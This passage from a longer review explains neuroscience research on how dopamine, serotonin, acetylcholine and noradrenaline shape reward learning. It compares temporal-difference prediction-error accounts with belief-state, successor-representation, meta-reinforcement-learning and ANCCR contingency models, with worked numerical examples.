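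Dopamine release in the ventral striatum was larger and lasted longer after large rewards. Using light to prolong the dopamine response to a small reward gave the mice much, but not all, of the learning benefit of a large one. Dopamine therefore contributes to fast learning. The rest of the benefit may come from something else about a large reward, such as its taste or its effect on thirst.

A larger reward also speeds learning by producing a larger error, so the study does not show that dopamine sets the learning rate. Suppose a mouse starts to act on a cue when the cue's value reaches 0.9, and the learning rate is fixed at 0.05. This takes 45 trials with a reward of 1 but two with a reward of 10. Neither a larger error nor a higher learning rate explains the better memory between sessions without a further assumption, because the simple learning rule includes no forgetting between sessions.

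### Serotonin

Serotonin reaches much of the brain from cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (2002) proposed that the two oppose each other. It linked tonic serotonin to the average rate of reward and tonic dopamine to the average rate of punishment, and suggested that phasic serotonin might signal errors in predicting punishment. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* explains that other researchers reversed the tonic roles, linking serotonin to punishment and dopamine to reward. According to Wu Tsai Neuro, Stanford University's neuroscience institute, the main alternative is the synergy hypothesis, in which dopamine handles short-term rewards and serotonin long-term benefits.

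Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues tested these ideas in a *Nature* study, using mice engineered to allow control of both dopamine and serotonin neurons in the same animal. Rewards raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and lowered serotonin. The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning* reports that mice failed to learn a conditioning task when the team both weakened the dopamine response and stimulated serotonin neurons. Either change alone made learning worse but did not prevent it.

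This is good evidence that the two transmitters oppose each other in reinforcement, but not that serotonin changes the learning rate. The combined manipulation also made the mice drink less sugar water, and Cardozo Pinto thinks the manipulation made the sugar less pleasurable. In the learning rule, that would mean a smaller reward r, not a smaller learning rate α. Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department describes a later study in *Nature Communications* that identified a pathway in the reward circuitry through which the two transmitters have opposing effects.

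Other experiments complicate the idea of serotonin as a brake. *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons inhibit operant responding for reward* (Browne, Abela and colleagues, 2018) traced the inhibition to serotonin fibres in the ventral tegmental area, not those in the accumbens. In *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement*, mice of one genetic line worked to stimulate their own serotonin neurons, while mice of another did not. Some raphe cells excite dopamine neurons directly, so stimulating the region can be rewarding even if serotonin in the accumbens opposes reward. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013) found that l-DOPA, which raises dopamine, and citalopram, which acts on serotonin, had different but not opposite effects in people.

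Serotonin also affects patience. Kayoko Miyazaki and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice waited longer for delayed food when light activated their serotonin neurons. The activation may have suppressed immediate action or reduced how much the food's value fell with delay.

Other experiments provide evidence that serotonin affects the learning rate itself. In 2018, Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues found that stimulating serotonin neurons made mice learn faster from rewards, though the effect appeared only in choices after long gaps between trials. Cooper Grossman, Bilal Bari and Jeremiah Cohen (2022) recorded serotonin neurons while mice chose between options whose payoffs changed. The activity of many of these neurons tracked the animals' uncertainty, and suppressing serotonin neurons changed learning in much the same way as removing the adjustable learning rate from a model. Serotonin is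 therefore a plausible source of the changing rate that Mah and colleagues did not find in dopamine.

### Acetylcholine

Acetylcholine reaches the cortex mostly from the basal forebrain. The striatum has its own acetylcholine-releasing cells, which fire steadily and often pause at a reward or an important cue. If dopamine strengthens a synapse only when it coincides with such a pause, the effective learning rate without a pause would be close to zero, however large the dopamine burst.

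The gate may also open partway. In a 2015 computer model by Nicholas Franklin and Michael Frank, long pauses made a learner less sensitive to chance outcomes, while short ones helped it respond to real changes. The model adjusted the pause length according to its own uncertainty.

Recent recordings show that the pause depends on learning rather than being an automatic reaction to reward. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, mice learned over 15 days to press a lever for a reward, and the dip and rebound in acetylcholine after the reward began to reflect whether the mouse's action had produced the reward. D1 neurons triggered the dip, so the cells whose synapses are changing may help make those changes possible. *Spatially heterogeneous acetylcholine dynamics in the striatum promote behavioral flexibility* linked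 striatal acetylcholine to mice's ability to change their choices in a virtual maze, where the rewarded arm switched once they had learned it.

### Noradrenaline and two kinds of uncertainty

Noradrenaline reaches most of the cortex from a small brainstem nucleus, the locus coeruleus. In 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the unreliability a learner already knows about, such as the chance of tails on a fair coin. Unexpected uncertainty arises when outcomes suggest that the rules have changed.

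To interpret a cue's failures, a learner needs to know how reliable the cue has been. Suppose a cue has been right 95% of the time and then fails three times running. This has a probability of about 0.01% if nothing has changed, but 12.5% if the cue has become useless and is right only half the time, so the failures favour a change by 1,000 to 1. If the cue had been right only 60% of the time, three failures would have a probability of 6.4% without any change, and would favour a change by only about 2 to 1. In Yu and Dayan's theory, acetylcholine signals this known unreliability, so a high level of it raises the amount of noradrenaline needed before the learner abandons its old beliefs.

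Much of the human evidence for noradrenaline's role in learning comes from the pupil, which widens when the locus coeruleus is active. Matthew Nassar and colleagues (2012) asked people to predict a series of numbers whose average sometimes jumped. Pupil size changed with the likelihood of a jump, and unexpected sounds that affected the pupil also altered how much people learned from the next number. But acetylcholine and serotonin can affect pupil size too, so the result does not establish that noradrenaline was responsible.

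Serotonin neurons followed both kinds of uncertainty, which counts against a strict division of labour. The dopamine responses in Mah's rats also count against it. The longer a rat waited for water that might never come, the more surprising the water was when it arrived, and the larger the dopamine response. Dopamine therefore reflected expected uncertainty about the outcome, but not the unexpected uncertainty that followed a change of block. Noradrenaline is unlikely to change the learning rate in the accumbens core directly, because few of its fibres reach that region. It could still affect learning there through the cortex, where noradrenaline fibres are plentiful.

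## States, world models and the prefrontal cortex

A prediction error depends on what situation the learner thinks it is in. If no food has come three seconds after a tone, a rat that still expects food has a negative prediction error, but a rat that has concluded the trial is unrewarded does not. TD learning assigns values to states, which are the learner's summaries of its present situation. In the 1997 model, a state was little more than the time since a cue. When the learner can't be sure of its state from its senses, it can use a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible situations.

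### How uncertainty changes the error

In a book chapter on dopamine and TD learning, Starkweather and Uchida give the belief-state version of the equations. The predicted value is an average over states,

V(t) = Σ wᵢbᵢ(t),

where bᵢ(t) is the probability that the animal is in state i and wᵢ is the value stored for that state. The error then changes each stored value in proportion to the animal's belief in that state:

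wᵢ ← wᵢ + αbᵢ(t)δ(t).

Suppose one cue is always followed by a reward of 1, and another is followed by the same reward on 90% of trials. When the reward comes, it is equally likely to come one, two or three seconds after the cue, and the discount factor is 0.95 per second. With the second cue, the animal becomes less sure of a reward as it waits. At the start of the trial, the chance of a reward at three seconds is 0.3 and the chance of no reward is 0.1. If two seconds pass without a reward, only these possibilities remain, so the probability of reward falls from 90% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

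| Time of reward | Belief that reward will come (90% cue) | Error with the 100% cue | Error with the 90% cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 90% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2 seconds | 86% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 3 seconds | 75% | 0 | 0.25 |

A later reward produces a smaller error with the 100% cue, because the animal knows that the reward must now be close, but a larger error with the 90% cue, because the animal has begun to stop expecting one. A learner that tracked only the time since the cue would have the same error at all three reward times (about 0.67 with the 100% cue and 0.70 with the 90% cue), because it would keep predicting rewards even after the reward had come.

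Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, found that when water always followed an odour, dopamine neurons in mice responded less to the water the later it came after the odour, but when it followed on only 90% of trials, they responded more the later it came. A belief state also lets the TD model cancel its prediction after an early reward, because the animal can infer that the wait is over.

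Beliefs about the size of a reward also affect the dopamine response. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, 11 mice smelled the same odour before small drops of sugar water in some blocks of five trials and before large drops in others. In rare blocks, the drops were of intermediate size. Dopamine did not rise steadily with drop size, although it should have if the mice had simply averaged their experience. This result is predicted if the mice were trying to work out which block they were in, because they might then take a slightly enlarged small drop as a good outcome in a small block and a slightly reduced large drop as a poor outcome in a large block.

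Inference also lets an outcome change the estimated value of options the animal did not choose. If a mouse knows that only one of two options is good at a time, a failure on the left is evidence that the right is good. A learner that stores a separate value for each option would update only the left value. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* tested for this difference and found that dopamine in the accumbens core reflected past outcomes of both options. Belief-state errors also fit recent experiments on cue–reward contingency, according to *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025).

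### Where the state and the timing come from

The medial prefrontal cortex seems to supply part of the belief. In *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018) silenced it on one side of the brain while recording optogenetically identified dopamine neurons. Water came 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour. In mice that received water on 90% of trials, silencing stopped the dopamine response from growing with the delay. In mice that always received water, the response still shrank with the delay.

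Dopamine still dipped at the right moment when a reward failed to arrive, so the silencing had not simply disrupted the animals' sense of time. Some neurons also still responded differently to earlier and later rewards. Among neurons with a clear trend in the 90% task, nine out of ten responded more to later rewards in control sessions, but only seven out of 16 did during silencing. The other nine responded less to later rewards, as if reward were certain. A model reproduced these results when its belief stayed fixed at certainty of reward in 60% of the simulations. The mice's licking did not change, but the intact prefrontal cortex on the other side may have been enough to guide it, so the effect on behaviour remains unknown.

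Timing depends on a different region, the ventral striatum. In 2016, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues recorded from putative dopamine neurons in rats with damage to this region, during a task that varied either the timing or the number of rewards. The neurons still signalled errors about the number of rewards, but no longer about their timing. The rats could evidently still predict how much reward a state would bring, but not when it would come. In human imaging, *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum* reports that activity in the VTA followed the TD error, while activity in the ventral striatum reflected how accurately people predicted the time of the outcome.

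These lesion results do not fit easily with the view that the accumbens supplies the whole prediction. In the muscimol experiment described earlier, silencing the lateral accumbens increased the dopamine response to predicted water, which suggests that it also weakened the prediction of the amount. The lesions may have affected different parts of the ventral striatum than the muscimol did, or other regions may have taken over its role before the recordings.

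### Model-free and model-based learning

A model-free learner stores values learned from experience. A model-based learner learns what leads to what and calculates values from that knowledge when it needs them. Suppose a hungry rat learns that one exit of a maze leads to food and another to water. If the rat later becomes thirsty, it can head for the water at once if its learning is model-based. If its learning is model-free, it has to visit the exits while thirsty before its values change. The belief-state learner described above combines the two methods by using a model of the task to infer its state and learning the values of states from experience.

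Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task in 2011 to separate the two kinds of learning in people. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to one screen, X, on 70% of trials and to another, Y, on 30%. B does the reverse. On either screen, the person makes another choice, which is rewarded with a probability that drifts slowly over the session.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose that both screens are worth 0.5, that a person chooses A and unexpectedly arrives at Y, and that a win there raises Y's value to 0.7. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because A was followed by a win. A model-based learner calculates

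A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56,

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64,

and switches to B. Daw and colleagues found that most people's choices combined the two patterns. Functional MRI signals in the ventral striatum also reflected errors based on both kinds of value, although researchers had expected that signal to be purely model-free.

However, a person or animal can produce the model-based pattern without planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that in some versions of the task, an experienced subject can learn a rule such as "when Y is giving rewards, choose B". The subject then only needs to infer which screen is giving rewards.

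*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* tested dopamine's part in such inference with a two-step task for mice. Dopamine followed prediction errors based on values the mice could only have inferred from the structure of the task. Rewards strongly affected the mice's next choices, but stimulating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome did not. For these practised mice, a reward apparently served as evidence about the current state of the task, which could change their choices without dopamine changing any stored values. The result is compatible with the experiments in which dopamine caused learning, since those animals were learning about new cues. But it means that a correlation between dopamine and an animal's next choice is poor evidence that dopamine caused the choice.

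### Learning associations without value

Geoffrey Schoenbaum, Thorsten Kahnt and their colleagues make the stronger claim that phasic dopamine signals violated expectations in general and drives learning about how events are connected (Sharpe and Schoenbaum, 2018). The reward prediction error would then be one part of a broader signal. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, argue for this view using studies in rats and people, and note that few experiments had tested the assumption that dopamine plays no part in learning about features without value.

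Much of the evidence comes from sensory preconditioning. Experimenters repeatedly present a rat with two neutral cues, A and then B, without reward. They then pair B with food. When they later present A alone, the rat goes to the food port, although food never followed A. The rat must have connected A with B before either had any value. According to *Preconditioned cues have no value*, A acquires no value of its own, and the rat's response depends on its knowledge that A leads to B and B to food.

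Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) added blocking to this procedure in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*. After rats had learned that A led to B, the researchers presented A and a new cue together before B. A already predicted B, so the rats learned little about the new cue. But if the researchers briefly stimulated dopamine neurons when B began, and later paired B with food, the rats responded to the new cue as a sign of food. In another experiment, suppressing the neurons between two neutral cues prevented the rats from connecting the cues normally.

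As in the earlier unblocking experiment with sugar water, the stimulation could have acted as a reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes an experiment to distinguish this explanation from faster learning about the connection between A and B. Rats that experience A and B together 48 times instead of the usual 12 respond less to A at the test. Stimulating the neurons on many pairings should therefore bring on this decline sooner if it speeds up learning about the connection, but increase responding if it adds value. The stimulated rats responded less, which is hard to explain if every burst adds value to the preceding cue.

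Work from another laboratory also suggests that dopamine contributes to learning associations between neutral cues. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) reports that rats learned less about the pairing of two neutral stimuli if they were first given drugs that block D1 or D2 receptors. The researchers measured this learning through fear of a later shock, so the result did not depend on the rats' appetite for food. But a drug or a burst of stimulation can affect learning even if the natural dopamine signal carries no prediction error about the cues. Dopamine might only need to be present, or it might draw the rat's attention to the cues.

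Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) therefore measured natural dopamine release while rats heard sound A before B and sound C before D, with no reward (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*). In 14 rats, each sound at first evoked a burst of dopamine in both the accumbens core and the dorsomedial striatum. Over 12 trials the responses shrank, as they would if the sounds were losing their novelty. But the responses to B and D, which the other sounds predicted, shrank faster than those to A and C.

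Two smaller experiments tested whether this difference depended on prediction. In five rats, the researchers reversed the order of the sounds, and the responses to B and D returned immediately. In six others, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, although the response took up to three seconds to develop. Neither simple habituation nor a general expectation of a second sound can explain this second result, so the rats seem to have learned which sound came next.

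### Errors about the identity of a reward

Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. In a 2017 experiment by Takahashi's group, the neurons fired more when chocolate milk unexpectedly replaced vanilla milk, or the reverse, although the rats liked the two equally. A single number cannot specify which flavour has changed, so other brain regions would need more information to learn the new one.

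Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, looked for information about the content of prediction errors in the pattern of firing across neurons. Rats received equally preferred grape and tropical punch drinks, and the flavour sometimes changed without warning. Individual neurons responded similarly to both changes, but a computer program could identify the new flavour from the combined activity of 30 putative dopamine neurons. It succeeded only for drops whose flavour had changed, and mainly during the first ten trials after the change, so the activity did not simply reflect taste.

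The same study found a similar effect in people who smelled sweet or savoury food odours. Patterns in midbrain functional MRI distinguished the odours with about 63% accuracy when the odour was unexpected, and no better than chance afterwards. Neither result shows that the brain uses the information. The 30 neurons came from seven rats, so no single rat's striatum received the full pattern, and functional MRI is not specific to dopamine.

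### Can a value error explain these findings?

One reply is to keep the value error and give the learner a better model of the task. Gershman (2017) proposed that dopamine errors depend on probabilistic beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related. An animal that believes A leads to B can revise its estimate of A's value when it learns that B predicts food. This would explain the results in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, which used sensory preconditioning in 14 rats. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* recounts that dopamine neurons responded at the test to a cue that had never directly preceded food.

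Measurements of dopamine release fit this account less well. In Costa and colleagues' control rats, dopamine in the accumbens rose equally to A and C at the test, although the rats visited the food port more during A. Inferred value also cannot explain the dopamine responses in the first phase, when none of the sounds predicted anything of value.

Another reply is that the brain computes a separate value error for each kind of reward. In the reward-bases model that Beren Millidge and colleagues published in 2024, the brain predicts rewards such as food and water separately and weights the predictions by current need. If equally good chocolate milk replaces vanilla, the chocolate error is +1 and the vanilla error is −1. These add up to zero, but dopamine neurons respond only weakly to negative errors. If their firing reflects negative errors at a fifth of their size, the total becomes +0.8,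 and the average neuron appears to respond to the change in flavor even though the value is the same.

This explanation fits the average response, but Stalnaker and colleagues found that neurons with larger responses to one flavour change also tended to have larger responses to the other. If each neuron tracked a single flavour, one change should have excited it and the other inhibited it. The explanation could still hold if neurons mix several channels. Rachel Lee, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed a related model in 2024, in which different dopamine neurons calculate their errors from different features of the situation. Neither model explains why an unexpected neutral sound should produce an error.

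A more general solution is to predict features as well as rewards. Costa and colleagues favour a model that includes something like the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. For each feature j, such as a particular sound, the learner predicts how much of it to expect in the future, with later occurrences counted for less. The error is

δⱼ(t) = xⱼ(t) + γMⱼ(t+1) − Mⱼ(t),

where xⱼ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and Mⱼ is the prediction. If the feature is reward, this is the ordinary TD error.

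According to the equation, once neutral sound A predicts neutral sound B, the error about B should move back to A, just as a reward error moves back to a cue. If dopamine reflects the sum of the errors, the response to A should then grow, but it shrank. Costa and colleagues use this as evidence that the sounds had no intrinsic value, but it is also evidence against a summed feature error, unless a declining response to novelty hid the growth.

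Akam and Mark Walton suggested in 2021 that a value error and a separate surprise signal, both well established in dopamine recordings, might together be enough to explain dopamine's role in model-based learning. The surprise signal could make an animal learn more about a neutral event without specifying what to learn. Starkweather and Uchida raise a related problem for the broader theory, which is that nobody knows how the cells receiving dopamine would tell an error about flavour from an error about value. There is now fairly strong evidence that dopamine helps animals connect neutral events, but much weaker evidence that it also specifies which events to connect.

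### Orbitofrontal cortex: values or a map of states?

The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is a leading candidate for the source of these predictions. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons there in 2006 while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chooses one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B, then a drop of A is worth three times as much to it as a drop of B. Some neurons reflected the value of one of the offers on this scale, others reflected the value of the chosen juice, and a third group reflected which juice the monkey chose. The side on which each juice appeared made little difference to their firing. These neurons carry the information a monkey would need to compare different kinds of goods.

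In people, activity in the nearby ventromedial prefrontal cortex varies with the value of goods as different as food, money and trinkets. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2007 that patients with damage there made less consistent choices between simple options, for example preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A.

Robert Wilson, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the orbitofrontal cortex instead holds a map of task states, and that this map matters most when the senses do not reveal the state. If a rat has learned to go left for food and the food then moves to the right, the map lets the rat treat this as a new state and keep its old knowledge for later. Without the map, it has to unlearn the old value each time the food moves. This would explain why orbitofrontal damage often slows reversal learning while leaving simple learning intact. The proposal is also compatible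 with neurons that encode value, because the expected outcome can be part of what defines a state.

The preconditioning experiments support the map account. When Costa and colleagues silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex at the test, rats still responded more to B, which had preceded food, than to D. But they no longer responded more to A than to C, and the dopamine response to A fell. If the region just stored the values of cues, the response to B should have fallen too. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* also reports that orbitofrontal and hippocampal damage had different effects on dopamine responses to changes of flavour. Starkweather and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the possible states and the medial prefrontal cortex calculates how likely each one is.

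Researchers also disagree about whether the values represented in the orbitofrontal cortex guide choice or learning. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues found that weak electrical stimulation of the region could bias monkeys towards particular offers, while stronger stimulation made their choices more variable, which is direct evidence that the region takes part in choice. In 2022, Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody reached a different conclusion using a two-step task for rats. The neurons they recorded represented the value of the expected outcome more strongly than the values of the options, and the effects of silencing them fitted a model in which the values served learning but not choice. The monkeys were comparing visible offers, while the rats relied on memories of past rewards, so the results may differ because of the tasks as much as the species.

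### Dopamine as the trainer of a second learner

Jane Wang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed in 2018 that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a fast learner in its own right. They called this meta-reinforcement learning. Their model of the prefrontal cortex and connected regions is a recurrent neural network, in which activity at one moment feeds into activity at the next:

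hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; θ).

Here h is the network's activity, o is what it observes, a and r are its last action and reward, and θ stands for the strengths of its connections. A dopamine-like prediction error changes θ gradually over many related tasks. When the researchers then fix θ and give the network a new task, it can still learn because its activity carries information about its recent actions and rewards.

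Harry Harlow observed this kind of learning in monkeys in the 1940s. Each problem offered two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After hundreds of problems, the monkeys chose at random on the first trial of a new problem, but from the second trial on they almost always chose correctly. Wang's network learned to do the same with pairs of images. In another simulation, it learned faster when rewards changed often than when they were stable, even though its connections were fixed. The brain may therefore not need a separate chemical signal for every change in the learning rate.

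The network's behaviour in the two-step task is most relevant to dopamine. Wang and colleagues trained the network with a model-free algorithm, but it came to choose as a model-based learner would. Its reward prediction errors also reflected the structure of the task, because they depended on values that the network had inferred. On this account, model-based dopamine signals can be ordinary reward prediction errors, because the network that supplies the prediction has learned how the task works.

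The theory fits practised animals better than untrained ones, because the simulated network needed extensive training on related tasks. A defender of the theory would have to argue that evolution or earlier experience enabled the untrained mice to succeed quickly in the six-source arena. The algorithm that adjusted the network's connections also has no agreed counterpart in the brain.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the proposed division between slow learning through changes in synapses and fast learning through changes in activity. Over many sessions, mice became better at a task in which the more rewarding of two options kept switching. Blocking a form of synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex impaired this gradual improvement. Expert mice could still learn from trial to trial without that plasticity, but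 silencing the region's activity impaired them. The theory predicts this pattern, although the experiment did not show that dopamine caused the slow changes. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, also link meta-learning to changes in prefrontal activity.

A comparison of people and macaques suggests that adapting to a change in rewards depends heavily on the brain regions that use the prediction error. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, studied a task in which one option always gave a reward and the other never did, until the two switched, so a single missing reward was enough to reveal the switch. People changed their choice after 96% of missing rewards and three macaques after 71%, even though functional MRI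 showed reward prediction errors in similar brain regions in both species. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex helped predict the next choice much more in people than in macaques. A computer program could often identify the best action from the macaques' error-related activity, even when the animals did not take it.

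## Learning causes by looking back from rewards

The theories described so far mostly assume that animals learn what follows a cue. Vijay Namboodiri, whose rival model of dopamine was mentioned earlier, proposes that animals mainly learn what comes before a reward. On his account, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens signals that an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

### Contingency

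Contingency is the extent to which a cue changes the probability of an outcome. The usual measure is

ΔP = P(reward | cue) − P(reward | no cue),

where the vertical bar means "given". If food follows 75% of tones and never comes otherwise, the contingency is 0.75. If food is just as likely without the tone, the contingency is zero, even though the tone and the food occur together as often as before. Rescorla's experiments with tones and shocks showed that animals are sensitive to this difference.

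Contingency also differs from value, which includes rewards that would have come without the cue. For example, where food is plentiful, an animal may be in a high-value state when it hears a tone that has no contingency with food.

ΔP works only if an experimenter can divide time into trials with and without the cue. An animal outside the laboratory has to work out contingencies from a continuous stream of events.

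### How the model works

Namboodiri illustrates his idea with a person who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. The person thinks back, identifies the restaurant as the likely cause and avoids it in future. Looking back can take less effort than predicting, because an animal encounters many cues but few rewards.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR, pronounced "anchor"). Each cue leaves a memory trace E that fades with time. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the first steps as equations. Whenever a reward arrives, the learner updates its average of the cue's trace at rewards:

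M_reward ← M_reward + α(E − M_reward).

It also keeps a baseline, which it updates all the time:

M_baseline ← M_baseline + α₀(E − M_baseline).

The difference M_reward − M_baseline is the backward contingency. It is positive if the cue precedes rewards more often than chance would produce. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to convert the backward association into a forward prediction:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

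The learner takes a weighted sum of the backward and forward contingencies to get the net contingency, then adjusts it for what other cues already explain. Dopamine signals the resulting score. Once a cue's score passes a threshold, the cue becomes a meaningful event, and the animal starts to look for the cue's causes too.

Suppose a session has 400 equal periods. A tone sounds in 40 of them, and a reward follows in 30 of those 40. A second session is the same but adds 30 rewards without the tone. A third session follows the first, and the tone continues but all rewards stop. The table uses simple probabilities instead of fading traces and weights the two contingencies equally.

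| Quantity | Training | Extra rewards | No rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rewards that the tone preceded | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (not updated) |
| Base rate of the tone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Backward contingency | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| P(reward given tone), from Bayes' rule | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Forward contingency (the row above minus the overall reward rate) | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Net contingency | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

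The extra rewards halve the backward association, although the tone predicts reward as well as before. When rewards stop, the forward prediction falls to zero and the animal stops responding. The backward association does not change, because only a reward can update it. This would explain why animals relearn quickly after extinction.

### Tests against temporal-difference learning

Jeong and colleagues expected the two theories to predict different results in eleven tests, which they ran in mice. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest.

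In the simplest test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. The first drop is completely unexpected, so the prediction error should start at its highest and then fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. ANCCR predicts this growth because it scores the sugar by comparing two average rates that both start near zero.

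TD learning might explain this result if the animals were still discovering how good the sugar was, but Jeong and colleagues point out that the mice licked at high rates from the first drop. Licking is a coarse measure of value, since a mouse may lick equally fast for rewards it values differently, but the result is still hard for the standard theory to explain. The dopamine response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas a TD learner that tracks time since the last drop should have a larger prediction error when a drop comes early.

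Another test lengthened the delay between a tone and sugar from three seconds to nine. The mice soon began licking later, but the dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. Campbell's team estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, at which six more seconds should have cut the tone's value to about 2% of its earlier level. A factor of 0.9 would have left 53%. ANCCR predicts little change because nine seconds is still short compared with the gap between trials.

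Two further results concern what the mice remembered and how they learned:

- After the sugar stopped, dopamine still rose at the tone long after the mice had stopped licking in anticipation. Simple TD learning predicts that both responses should disappear together.
- In a sequence of two cues and a reward, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their TD model predicted no learned behaviour and a dip in dopamine at the first cue. Every mouse learned, and the first cue came to evoke a rise.

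The last result seems to conflict with the second-order conditioning experiment, in which inhibiting dopamine at a learned light reduced learning about an earlier sound. But no pellets followed in that experiment, so the rats could not have learned about the sound directly from a reward.

Jeong and colleagues also saw no sign that the dopamine response moved gradually back from the reward to the cue. Amo and colleagues reported such a shift in the same year, so this test is largely inconclusive.

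### Is TD learning too flexible to refute?

Jeong and colleagues concede that some unknown choice of states might let a TD model fit their data. They consider this freedom a defect because a theory that allows any set of states cannot fail a test. Namboodiri extends this criticism in *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, published in The Transmitter. He argues that TD learning is a family of models with different mechanisms, and that no single member explains all the findings that researchers attribute to prediction errors. The family cannot be falsified if researchers credit it with every member's successes but count each failure only against the member that failed. Some colleagues have told him that TD learning is a framework for thinking and was never meant to be falsifiable. He partly sympathises, but doubts that such a framework can provide the predictions that biologists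 need.

In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Naoshige Uchida of Harvard University replies that Jeong and colleagues tested only fairly simple versions of TD learning, which researchers already knew were incomplete. He also denies that looking back distinguishes ANCCR, since a TD learner also learns backwards when it uses an error at the time of a reward to correct the values of earlier states. He sees the main difference in what the models learn. A TD learner estimates value at every moment, while ANCCR learns conditional probabilities and does most of its computation when something important happens.

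Uchida also names two findings that ANCCR explains poorly. When a reward fails to arrive, dopamine dips further after a cue that predicted it with 90% probability than after one that predicted it with 10%. This follows directly from the prediction error account, but ANCCR needs extra assumptions. The other finding is that dopamine jumps when researchers suddenly move a mouse closer to a reward in virtual reality. Jeong and colleagues claim their model reproduces this, but Uchida's group examined the output of the model's code and disagrees.

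### Extra rewards with and without a cue

In a study from Uchida's laboratory, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two theories more directly. Thirty mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. Odour A came on 40% of trials, an odour that predicted nothing came on 20%, and the remaining 40% were blank.

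The researchers then added water on 75% of the blank trials for one group. This raised the probability of water without odour A from 0 to 0.5, so ΔP fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Another group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. This group controlled for the possibility that mice given twice as much water were less thirsty. ΔP for odour A also fell to 0.25 in this group, and in both groups odour A preceded only half of the rewards. Both ΔP and ANCCR therefore predict similar changes in the two groups.

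Mice given unannounced rewards licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell substantially. Mice given announced rewards did not lick less. The study's abstract describes their dopamine response as unchanged too, but it fell by a small but statistically significant amount in the five mice recorded.

TD learning can explain this pattern because the response to a cue is the change in value when the cue appears. Unannounced rewards could come at any moment between trials, so they raise the value of waiting, and odour A then increases it by less. If odour C always comes before the extra rewards, they are never immediate, and discounting keeps the value of waiting lower.

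The explanation depends on how the model represents the gap between trials:

| What the model assumes about the gap | Predicted response to odour A |
|---|---|
| No states in the gap | No change in either group |
| The mouse times the gap perfectly | A similar fall in both groups |
| One constant background state | The observed pattern, but only with unusually steep discounting |
| A belief that shifts from "early in the gap" to "next trial soon" | The observed pattern with ordinary discounting |

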